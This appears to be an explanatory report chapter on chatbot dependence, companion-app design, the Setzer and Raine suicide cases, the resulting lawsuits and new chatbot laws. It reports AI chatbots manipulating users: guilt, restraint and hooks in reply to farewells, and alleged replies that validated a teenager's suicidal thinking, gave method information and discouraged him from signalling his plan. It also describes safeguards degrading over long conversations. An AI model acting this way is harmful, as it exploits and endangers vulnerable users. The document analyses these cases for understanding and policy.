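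Reliance is not necessarily harmful either. People rely on friends and miss them when they are away, and in a good relationship attachment deepens after the early excitement fades. A widower who talks to a chatbot every evening and would be upset to lose it may sleep better and still see his children as often as before. Critics of the addiction scales argue that researchers should not call heavy use a disorder without evidence that a person has lost control of it and is suffering as a result. This objection is strongest against studies that measure only hours of use or attachment, and weaker when people give up sleep or company for the chatbot, or want it more while enjoying it less.

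Some people appear to benefit from chatbots and become dependent on them at the same time. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a group of companion-chatbot users whom researchers called "satisfied dependents" because they reported less loneliness but also more problematic use. A study that measured only loneliness or only dependence would miss one of these effects.

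## Companion apps and the death of Sewell Setzer

People can become attached to ChatGPT even though OpenAI sells it as a general assistant. Companion apps sell the attachment itself.

### How Replika and Character.AI work

Replika gives each user a single companion, which the user names and may talk to for years. Users also choose its appearance, and a paid subscription adds features such as making it a romantic partner. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), the product began as an attempt to recreate a dead friend. When the company removed erotic role-play in 2023, users described feeling something like grief.

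Character.AI offers millions of characters instead of one. Much of the public detail about the app comes from a complaint by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died in February 2024. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarises the complaint in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025) and treats her allegations as true only for the purposes of that ruling.

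Users create a character by entering a name, a description and a definition. They can write personas for themselves, which affect how characters treat them. The complaint alleges that the characters' behaviour still comes mainly from the company's programming and training data. Characters stutter, write "Uhm" and show the moving dots of someone typing, and many insist that they are real people when users ask. The app is free, but $9.99 a month buys faster replies and exclusive content. It was rated 12 and over until August 2024.

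Companions also need some form of memory. A language model does not remember previous conversations by itself, so the company stores earlier messages or facts about the user and adds some of them to the model's input before it replies. A companion can then ask on Wednesday how Tuesday's exam went. Garcia (2025) told a US Senate committee that this memory "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". Some apps also send push notifications or start conversations themselves.

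Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising. A company earns more from advertising the longer people spend on its app, and more from subscriptions the longer they go without cancelling. Both give it a reason to care about what happens when a user tries to leave.

### How the apps respond to a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found that users said goodbye in 11.5% of conversations on Flourish, a wellbeing app, and 23.2% on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. The share was over half in the longest conversations, though a word like "bye" is also more likely to appear in a longer conversation.

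The team then tested six popular companion apps with 200 farewells each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the companion before saying it was leaving. Two researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative. They judged 59% of replies manipulative on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI, 13.5% on Chai and none on Flourish. The average without Flourish was 37.4%.

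Of the 1,000 replies from those five apps, 128 suggested that the user was leaving too soon, 79 implied that leaving would hurt the companion, and 58 offered a reason to stay, such as a selfie the user had not seen. In 50 replies, the companion wrote as if it could physically stop the user from going. A few replies used more than one tactic.

De Freitas and colleagues interpret this as the apps' default behaviour, because it appeared after only four exchanges. But it may not be deliberate, and an audit of replies can't show whether a company trained its app to produce them. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chose popular characters, and a clingy lover or a kidnapper may behave this way because the role calls for it. Chai, which had published its method of selecting replies for engagement, had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps.

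To measure the effect on users, the team had 1,161 people talk for 15 minutes to a companion built on GPT-4, then send a farewell. Each person received one of six replies at random and could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a farewell exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The neutral reply in that experiment was slightly less warm than in the first.

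| Reply to the farewell | Average stay afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hook: it has "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint: it grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure: it complains of getting no answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
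| Guilt: "I exist solely for you" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

The hook kept people in the conversation about six times as long as a neutral goodbye did. The paper's headline figure of "up to 14×" is closer to the increase in messages. People stayed out of curiosity and did not expect to enjoy the conversation more. Replies that used guilt or restraint provoked anger, and some people wrote back only to protest. In a sample of people who replied, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely. In another experiment, the hook worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it did not depend on a long relationship.

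Using guilt or restraint to keep users from leaving would probably lose a company customers, but people who saw the curiosity hook were no more likely to say they would quit. The hook would do well in an A/B test that measured session length, and complaints might never reveal the problem. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), curiosity was less likely to keep people in the chat if they suspected manipulation, which gives users some defence.

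These experiments are strong evidence that a companion's wording can make people take longer to leave. The delay was only about 80 seconds, though, and nobody measured whether people came back the next day or became dependent.

### Two earlier cases

In March 2023, Belgian newspapers reported that a man in his thirties had died by suicide after spending six weeks talking to Eliza, a character on the Chai app. His widow shared the chat logs with journalists. She said he had become extremely anxious about climate change and used the chatbot as an outlet. It reportedly encouraged his belief that he could sacrifice himself in return for AI saving the planet, and told him they would live together in paradise. Chai's founder acknowledged the case and said the company was adding a message offering help when a conversation turned to unsafe topics.

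He was distressed about the climate before the conversations began, but the alleged replies treated a false belief as true and made death sound like a reunion. Chai was selecting replies for engagement at the time, though nobody has shown that this led to the replies he allegedly received.

OpenAI had encountered emotional reliance on a companion app before it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Replika, a companion app made by another company, used OpenAI's GPT-3 model for some of its replies, and in 2020 and 2021 OpenAI staff debated the attachment that Replika's users were forming.

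### Sewell Setzer's use of Character.AI

Setzer, who lived in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023. He talked to several characters, including one presented as a licensed therapist, but mostly to figures from *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys Targaryen. Garcia's complaint quotes romantic and sexual exchanges, including one in which the Daenerys character asked him to stay faithful and not to entertain other women's interest in him.

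According to the complaint, he became addicted within a couple of months, spent more time alone in his bedroom, left the school basketball team and later paid for the premium version. In an undated journal entry, he wrote that he could not go a day without the character and that they both became depressed when they were apart. If this account is accurate, he was emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

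His mental health and schoolwork declined over the following months. His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder. The therapist did not know about Character.AI and thought social media was the cause.

Setzer told the Daenerys character that he sometimes thought about killing himself. In an exchange that the California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes from a New York Times report, the character told him not to talk like that and said it would not let him hurt himself and would die if it lost him. The reply discouraged suicide, but it was phrased as a frightened lover would phrase it, and the quoted exchange includes no referral to a crisis service.

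On 23 February 2024 Setzer's parents took away his phone until the end of the school year. He found it five days later and wrote to the character that he would come home to her. The character urged him to. He died by suicide shortly afterwards.

Setzer's last quoted messages, written as part of the role-play, describe two lovers reuniting and do not mention death. A filter for explicit words would probably have missed them, but a system that took his earlier messages into account might have detected the danger.

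The journal is direct evidence of his attachment, but it is much harder to say whether it caused his illness or his death. The complaint places his decline after he started using the app, but he may have relied on the app more because he was already becoming ill. A few quoted exchanges from ten months of use aren't enough to distinguish these possibilities. They also don't show that engagement training made the character possessive, because jealous lovers are common in the fiction that language models learn from.

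### The lawsuit and its outcome

Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the app, in October 2024. She also sued its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas (not the Julian De Freitas who led the farewell study), and Google. Google had supplied the start-up with computing services, and in August 2024 it rehired both founders as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal.

According to the Free Speech Center, Character.AI said that its goal was to provide an "engaging and safe" space. The company told CBS News in 2024 that Setzer had rewritten some of the character's replies and had written the most sexually graphic ones himself. In court, the defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output and that the app was a service, which would place it outside product liability law. Google added that it had neither made nor distributed the app.

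On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but wrote that she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared the app to video games and social media, which courts have protected because people use them to communicate ideas or make editorial choices. They had not explained why words strung together by a language model express anything.

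The judge also allowed the product liability claims, which matter for engagement design. Courts don't usually treat ideas or words as products, but some have treated app features as products. When a court does so, a plaintiff can challenge a missing age check or a deceptively human interface without asking the court to judge each sentence a character wrote. Futurism reported that the judge also allowed the claim that Google had aided and abetted the company, and dismissed claims for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

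In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. The case ended without a trial, so no court decided whether Character.AI had contributed to Setzer's death.

The company had already changed its product for minors, though the changes depend on knowing a user's age. In December 2024 it announced a separate model for teenagers and a notice after an hour of use. In October 2025 it said it would end open-ended conversations with characters for everyone under 18 by 25 November, and limit them to two hours a day until then.

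### What the new laws require

California's first law on companion chatbots, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), took effect in January 2026. It covers any system that gives human-like responses and is capable of meeting a user's social needs over repeated conversations, so it may apply to some general assistants. Operators must:

- tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human;
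- maintain and publish a protocol to prevent content about suicide or self-harm, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service;
- warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors;
- tell users they know to be minors that they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content;
- report the number of crisis referrals to the state every year from July 2027.

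People who suffer an injury because of a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

Apart from the break reminder, the law deals with disclosure and crisis referral. The March 2025 draft went further, requiring operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. Legislators removed that rule before the bill passed.

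They addressed engagement again in a second law, SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. It is also called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a teenager whose parents are suing OpenAI over his death. The law, as published in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), applies mainly to children and sets defaults that only a parent can change. Push notifications and memory of past conversations are off, sessions are limited to one hour, and daily use is limited to two hours. Operators have more freedom with memory for users aged 16 and 17.

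The law also requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from simulating romantic interest in a child, claiming a special understanding of the child, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return often. Operators must also prevent "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". That wording may not cover a chatbot that calmly agrees with a child's false belief.

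Most of these duties begin in July 2027. The law itself takes effect in January 2027 and repeals SB 243's special protections for minors (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). The old protections therefore appear to lapse about six months before most of their replacements begin.

New York's 2025 law covers companion chatbots for users of all ages. Its definition of a companion refers to a chatbot's ability to retain a user's history and start unsolicited exchanges, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. These features can build attachment, but the law does not ban them.

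Illinois prohibited AI therapy in August 2025. Licensed professionals there may use AI for tasks such as keeping records, but a company may not offer a chatbot as a therapist. The law could apply to a character like the "licensed" therapist in the Setzer complaint, but it was not written mainly to regulate characters that act as girlfriends.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed the broadest controls on engagement in its draft rules on human-like AI. The draft would prohibit companies from making psychological control or addiction a design goal, and from obstructing users who want to leave an emotional companion. It would therefore cover the farewell tactics that De Freitas and colleagues studied, for adults as well as children.

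| Law or draft | Disclosure | Response to a crisis | Engagement design |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | When users could be misled; always for known minors | Referral for all users | Break reminders for known minors |
| California, Adam's Law | Repeated notices to children | Referral; if danger is imminent, notice to a linked parent or a direct route to a helpline | Limits on time, memory, notifications, flattery and romance for children |
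| New York | At the start and every three hours | Detection and referral | No direct limits beyond the reminders |
| Illinois | Consent for some uses of AI by therapists | No general duty for companions | None |
| China, December 2025 draft | Notice that the user is talking to AI | A person takes over and contacts a guardian or emergency contact | No designing for addiction or obstructing exit; a reminder after two hours |

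The evidence for the design rules is uneven. The farewell experiments support California's rule against discouraging breaks, and the British trial of relationship-seeking chatbots supports limits on simulated intimacy. In that trial, access to earlier conversations had little effect on most outcomes, which weakens the case for turning memory off. The evidence for time limits is weaker, because the heaviest users in the OpenAI and MIT trial chose how long to talk. All these studies involved adults, and children may respond differently.

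### Objections to the laws

Rules on what a chatbot may say are the most vulnerable to a free-speech challenge. In the United States, a law that restricts speech because of its content must serve a compelling purpose by the least restrictive means. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that SB 243's draft ban on encouraging engagement would fail this test. It doubted that addiction to chatbots was serious enough to justify restricting what every adult could experience. It also objected to the crisis protocol because the law did not clearly define an adequate one.

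Adam's Law partly answers that objection by focusing on children. Its rule on flattery may be harder to defend than a time limit or a ban on notifications, because it still requires someone to judge the content of a reply. Much depends on whether chatbot output is speech, which the Setzer ruling left open. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a page by the free-speech organisation FIRE, calls the judge's analysis cursory and points out that courts have barred similar claims against other media for decades. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also argues that the ruling was mistaken.

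Companies have objected to the scope of the laws. A coalition including the California Chamber of Commerce said it was unnecessary to remind people that a general assistant is not human. The Chamber called an early version of Adam's Law a step in the right direction but opposed it unless legislators amended it, in its letter *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026). OpenAI supported the law, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026).

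Protecting children also requires companies to collect more information about everyone. Under Adam's Law, an operator must determine each user's age or give all users the children's protections. Apps can often rely on an age bracket supplied by the phone's operating system. For browser users, California's proposed regulations would accept facial analysis, identity documents or cryptographic methods that reveal only whether someone is a minor. They would not accept a user's own statement of age. An adult who wants to discuss an illness anonymously may be reluctant to show an identity card first.

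Crisis rules create a similar conflict. If a child appears to be in imminent danger, the operator can alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's, and must tell the child it is doing so. The law makes an exception when an alert could put the child at risk of serious harm, but a chatbot company may not know what happens in that child's home. Operators must also keep, for at least three years, conversations that indicate a risk of serious self-harm. Those records could help a bereaved family find out what happened, but knowing they exist could deter a teenager from asking for help.

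Restrictions can also remove support that people value. The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis for legislators, acknowledges that companion chatbots can offer comfort, which fits the experiments on short-term loneliness. A child may have no trusted adult to talk to, and a ban on AI therapy doesn't provide a human therapist. Adam's Law allows chatbots to give children information about abuse, neglect and bullying, but requires operators to prevent chatbots from encouraging children to rely on them for emotional support. A cautious company may find it easier to exclude children altogether, which also exempts it from most of the law.

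## Adam Raine and the lawsuits over suicide

Adam Raine died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16. He had used ChatGPT, at first for schoolwork, rather than a companion app. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. California named its second chatbot law after him. Much of the public record of his conversations comes from the *First Amended Complaint*, in which the family's law firm, Edelson PC, quotes messages that support its case.

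### From homework to confiding

According to the complaint, Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024. He asked about geometry, chemical symbols and Spanish verbs, and in October he used it to study the rules for teenage drivers. Late that autumn he asked why he felt lonely, bored and anxious but not sad, and mentioned that his dog and his grandmother had recently died. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and offered to talk more. When he wrote that life was meaningless, it replied that this mindset "makes sense in its own dark way".

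A sympathetic friend might have written much the same. The family objects that these early replies kept inviting him to continue and did not suggest a mental health professional.

The later replies that Edelson PC quotes are much harder to defend. The firm alleges that ChatGPT gave Adam information about methods of suicide from January 2025, and that in March it kept talking after he uploaded photographs of injuries from earlier attempts. When he said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see", whereas it had seen everything. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan where someone would find it and try to stop him, ChatGPT asked him not to and added, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you."

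Shortly before his death, Adam wrote that he did not want his parents to think they had done something wrong. ChatGPT allegedly told him that he did not owe them his survival and offered to help him write them a letter. The complaint dates this exchange to five days before his death in one place and to the day before in another, so the timing needs to be checked against the full transcript.

By March, Adam Raine was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT, according to Edelson PC. OpenAI's automated moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, rising from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory had recorded that he was 16. The moderation system gave the last image he uploaded a self-harm score of 0%, although the lawyers say it showed his preparations for suicide.

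The lawyers also count 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because a chatbot's replies are often longer than a teenager's messages, and a reply that urges someone to call a suicide helpline also mentions suicide.

In the complaint, the family's lawyers blame changes in OpenAI's written rules for the model. In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, the company allegedly dropped a rule that the model should refuse to discuss self-harm, and instead told it to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and not to change the subject or end the conversation. In February 2025, OpenAI allegedly took suicide and self-harm off its list of prohibited content and told the model to take extra care instead. The lawyers say that Adam then went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. But the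 same rules applied to all other ChatGPT users, and Adam might have written more anyway as his condition worsened.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives an earlier date for the change in approach, saying that the company had trained its models since early 2023 to respond to talk of self-harm with empathy and steer people towards help. There can also be a reason other than engagement to continue the conversation, since a person in crisis may experience a bare refusal as another rejection.

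The lawyers also quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". The company was describing HH, the update it released two weeks after Adam died and withdrew in April 2025. His last weeks overlapped with GG, the late-March version that was also sycophantic, but most of his conversations were with earlier versions.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI responded in court on 25 November 2025, arguing that Adam's full chat history showed ChatGPT had not caused his death (Insurance Journal, 2025). The company said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times. It also said he had told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it, and that people around him had ignored his cries for help.

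The company also argued that Adam had misused the product. In its terms of use, it prohibited users from asking for advice about self-harm and told them not to rely on ChatGPT's output as their only source of truth, according to an account published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing disturbing and said that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

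The referrals do not contradict the family's main allegations, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and give dangerous information in another. If 100 referrals had each followed a different one of the 377 flagged messages, ChatGPT would have pointed Adam towards help after about a quarter of them. The number of referrals matters less than what else those replies contained and what came after them.

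The complaint itself supports OpenAI's point about his history. It quotes Adam as saying that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, so his suicidal thoughts can't have started with ChatGPT, though it could still have made him more likely to act on them.

OpenAI's misuse argument is weaker. The company trains ChatGPT to respond to people who say they want to die, so it expected some users to say this. A rule in the terms of use is unlikely to restrain a suicidal 16-year-old, though it may affect the company's legal liability.

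OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint contained selected portions of the chats that needed more context. It gave the court the transcripts under seal. In December it added that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed, leaving the court to decide what the public would see.

### How safeguards weaken in a long conversation

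On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, it said, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned intent, but after many messages give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. This fault could explain how both sides might be quoting the same transcript accurately.

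OpenAI did not explain why this happens, but the way language models work suggests a reason. A model writes each reply by continuing a text that includes the conversation so far. In a short exchange, that text does little to counteract the safety training. After hundreds of messages in which the chatbot has acted as a nonjudgmental confidant, the text makes another such reply more likely. An unsafe answer also becomes part of the text and can make further unsafe answers more likely.

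A long conversation is riskier even if the safeguards do not weaken at all. Suppose a chatbot gives a safe answer to 99% of dangerous messages, and each answer is independent of the others. Over 377 messages, the number that OpenAI's system allegedly flagged, the probability that every answer is safe is

0.99³⁷⁷ ≈ 0.02

or about 2%. With 99.9% reliability it would be 69%. These rates are hypothetical, but they show why a good score on single questions says little about someone who returns to the subject for months.

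Warning signs are sometimes spread over several conversations. A person might describe despair on Monday and ask an apparently practical question in a new chat on Thursday. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that updates improved safe responses by 50% in the company's tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% when the signs spanned several conversations.

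OpenAI had already said in 2025 that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in long, challenging conversations, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The two claims must come from different tests, because a score capped at 100% can rise by half only if it started at 67% or lower. OpenAI designed and ran both sets of tests, and neither result measures how often the safeguards fail for real people.

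### The other lawsuits

Seven more plaintiffs sued OpenAI in November 2025. They claimed that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide and harmful delusions even when those people had no earlier mental health problems (Fortune, 2025). Four of the suits concerned deaths and three came from people who said ChatGPT had harmed them psychologically. The table lists those four deaths and two later cases.

| Person who died | Age | Chatbot | What the family alleges |
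|---|---|---|---|
| Amaurie Lacey | 17 | ChatGPT | It answered his questions about methods |
| Zane Shamblin | 23 | ChatGPT | It encouraged and praised him in his last hours |
| Joshua Enneking | 26 | ChatGPT | He told it what he was about to do, and nobody raised an alarm |
| Joe Ceccanti | 48 | ChatGPT | He became psychotic while using it, then returned to it after leaving hospital and stopped therapy |
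| Jonathan Gavalas | 36 | Gemini | It drew him into a delusion that ended in his death |
| Mathias Habib | 15 | ChatGPT | It introduced dark philosophical ideas and romanticised death |

Gavalas's father sued Google over his son's October 2025 death. He alleges that Gemini convinced his son that he was on a secret mission to free his wife, a conscious AI, and that federal agents were pursuing him. He also alleges that the conversations led his son to attempt a mass-casualty attack near Miami International Airport. Google said that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis line many times. Adam's parents say that ChatGPT validated his despair, whereas Gavalas's father says that Gemini gave his son a false story in which dying made sense.

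Habib, who lived in Lebanon, died in April 2026. His father told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026), that "eudaimonia", an ancient Greek term for a life well lived, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. According to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), the family alleges that ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor after Habib mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius. He began to express suicidal thoughts in late March 2026, seven months after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model. If the allegations are accurate, the problem probably continued after GPT-4o was replaced.

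OpenAI has asked the public to reserve judgement. It says in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that the first filings in such cases often leave out relevant circumstances.

Many of the California suits now form a single coordinated proceeding, No. 5431. Judge Stephen Murphy combined 12 cases in San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, because they raised similar questions about the same product. OpenAI supported the move, while the Raines and the plaintiff in one other case opposed it. The order suspended all 12 cases, including the Raines' suit, the oldest of them, until a coordinating judge took over.

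The proceeding has grown quickly. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reported from a July hearing that there were about two dozen suits, that plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, and that the litigation could last for years. Focal News reported that 33 suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman by 1 December. KQED described the families as still learning whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

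Rulings elsewhere have so far dealt with procedure. In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself after using ChatGPT. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported that he refused because the related state cases would not resolve every claim. He did not decide whether ChatGPT had contributed to the deaths.

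State governments have taken a different approach in suing OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026 under its consumer protection law and common law, and the Florida Attorney General's Office also seeks to hold Altman personally liable. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own suits. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. The states also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. They cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependency.

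A state that sues over misleading safety claims generally does not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, but it still needs evidence that the company's statements were misleading. The states that filed the eight October suits share lawyers, and large parts of their complaints are identical, so the suits are not eight independent investigations.

### Product, service or speech

The families' strongest legal claims depend on a court treating ChatGPT as a product. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer can owe damages for a defect even if it took reasonable care. In a negligence claim, the family must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, and courts have usually seen software that way, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an analysis published by the University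 of Minnesota's law journals. If OpenAI wins this argument, the strict liability claims would fail, but the negligence claims could continue.

Companies can also argue that chatbot replies are speech. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) explains that plaintiffs try to avoid this defence by aiming their complaints at guardrails, default settings, marketing and how a system responds to danger. The judge in the Setzer case let product claims proceed on similar reasoning, but that ruling does not bind California's courts. Design is also hard to separate from speech in the Raine case, because the evidence of a faulty design is largely text that ChatGPT wrote.

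### Defective design

The Raines argue that ChatGPT's design was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. Their complaint and the petition to coordinate the cases list the same five features: memory, human-like manners, sycophancy, persistent attempts to continue the conversation, and constant availability. The experiments on emotional dependence support the claim about human-like manners better than the one about memory.

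The Decoder reports that a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT. That fits the families' claim that the company wanted ChatGPT to take up more of people's social lives, but it does not show that anyone designed ChatGPT to isolate users.

Under California law, the Raines can show that ChatGPT's design was defective by showing that it fell short of what customers would expect, without proving that a safer design was possible. Whether one was possible can matter under the state's other test, which weighs the design's risks against its benefits. Edelson PC, the Raines' law firm, points out that ChatGPT refuses to reproduce a copyrighted book, and argues that OpenAI could likewise have stopped its conversations with Adam. The firm adds that OpenAI claims to detect self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy.

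High accuracy still produces many false alarms when dangerous messages are rare. If a hypothetical 500 of every million messages concerned self-harm, a detector that is wrong 0.2% of the time about both kinds of message would flag 499 of the 500, but also 1,999 of the others, so four in five flags would be mistaken. Ending a conversation after one flag would therefore cut off many people by mistake. Hundreds of flags on one teenager's account are much harder to dismiss as errors, and a system could respond to that pattern by sending the case to a trained person instead of ending the conversation.

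### The duty to warn

The Raines say that OpenAI failed to warn customers about the risks of using ChatGPT. A separate question is whether a company must alert somebody when a particular user is in danger. In August 2025 OpenAI said that its staff could alert the police when a user posed an imminent threat to other people, but that it did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Enneking's family alleges that ChatGPT told him only imminent and specific plans would lead to a report, and that no report followed when he described such a plan.

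In a case about a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If the complaint is right about Adam's messages and the flags, it would be harder for OpenAI to argue that it could not have known he was in danger. But knowing that someone is in danger does not automatically create a legal duty to tell others. People may also stop talking about suicide if they expect to be reported.

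### Causation and the logs

The families also have to prove that ChatGPT helped cause the deaths. American courts traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, so they did not hold others legally responsible for the death even if their wrongdoing had contributed to it. Courts have made exceptions, for example when the defendant had custody of the person. In California, juries usually decide whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. The conduct does not have to be the only cause, but it is generally not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

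A transcript can't settle that last point, because it shows what Adam and ChatGPT wrote and when, but not what he would have done if he had never used ChatGPT. He might have confided in his brother, searched the internet for the same information or told nobody. That he used ChatGPT more over time doesn't settle it either, since his despair could have led him to use it more.

Some of the alleged replies are better evidence than others that ChatGPT played a causal role. OpenAI can argue that information about methods made little difference because it might have been available elsewhere. That argument is harder to make about the reply in which ChatGPT asked Adam not to leave a sign for his family. He had said that he wanted to leave one and hoped someone would stop him. If the quotation is fair, ChatGPT discouraged a specific step that might have led to his rescue, though nobody can know whether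 he would have left the sign or whether his family would have seen it in time.

Full transcripts, combined with medical records, relatives' testimony and messages to friends, might show whether Raine's plans advanced after particular replies and whether he had acted on suicidal thoughts before he began to confide in ChatGPT. This evidence could persuade a jury, even though it would not prove causation as an experiment would.

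The number of lawsuits says little about whether ChatGPT raises the suicide rate. About nine in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and at that rate about 63,000 of them would die by suicide in a year even if it had no effect:

700,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 63,000

The true figure would depend on users' ages and countries. Many of those people would probably have mentioned their distress to ChatGPT, so some terrible transcripts would exist even if the chatbot prevented more deaths than it caused. Such a benefit would not excuse a reply that helped cause one person's death.

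### Research on chatbots' answers, and people who say they helped

For a study by the research organisation RAND, Ryan McBain's team put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Clinicians had ranked the questions by risk. The chatbots generally refused to answer the most dangerous questions but were inconsistent on those of intermediate risk. McBain told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Fortune (2025), that conversations which begin innocuously "can evolve in various directions". The study did not test this, because the team asked each question on its own.

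Stanford researchers found in 2025 that chatbots could respond inappropriately to people with suicidal thoughts or psychosis, and sometimes made a crisis worse. Such tests can show that a reply is unsafe by clinical standards, but not how a suicidal person would react to it. Researchers could not ethically find that out by assigning people in crisis to a chatbot that they expected to harm them.

Other people say that a chatbot kept them alive. Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika and reported in 2024 that 3% said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. A few of the Reddit users who described ChatGPT's validation also credited it with saving their lives. Someone in crisis at night may type what they can't yet say to a parent or a doctor, and a reply that keeps them talking until the crisis passes could matter a great deal.

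These accounts have the same weakness as the lawsuits, because the students could not know what they would have done without Replika. They are still a reason to be cautious about the remedy Edelson PC suggests. If ChatGPT ended every conversation about suicide, it could not give the kind of replies the Raines describe, but it would also cut off people who had nobody else to talk to at the time.

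## Clinical reports of delusions during chatbot use

Lawyers choose which messages go into a legal complaint, whereas a psychiatrist treating a patient can ask about earlier illness, test for drugs and physical disease, talk to the family and see what happens after treatment. Detailed clinical reports began to appear in medical journals in late 2025, about two years after a Danish psychiatrist suggested that chatbots might bring on delusions.

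### Østergaard's hypothesis

Søren Dinesen Østergaard of Aarhus University warned about delusions during chatbot use in August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT came out, when nobody had verified a case. According to *ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025), he argued that talking to something that seems alive while knowing it is a machine is unsettling, and that this conflict could lead people prone to psychosis into delusions, especially if the chatbot confirmed far-fetched ideas. In one of his invented examples, a patient believed that a foreign intelligence agency was spying on him through the chatbot. In another, a patient believed he had used it to devise a climate plan that would save the planet.

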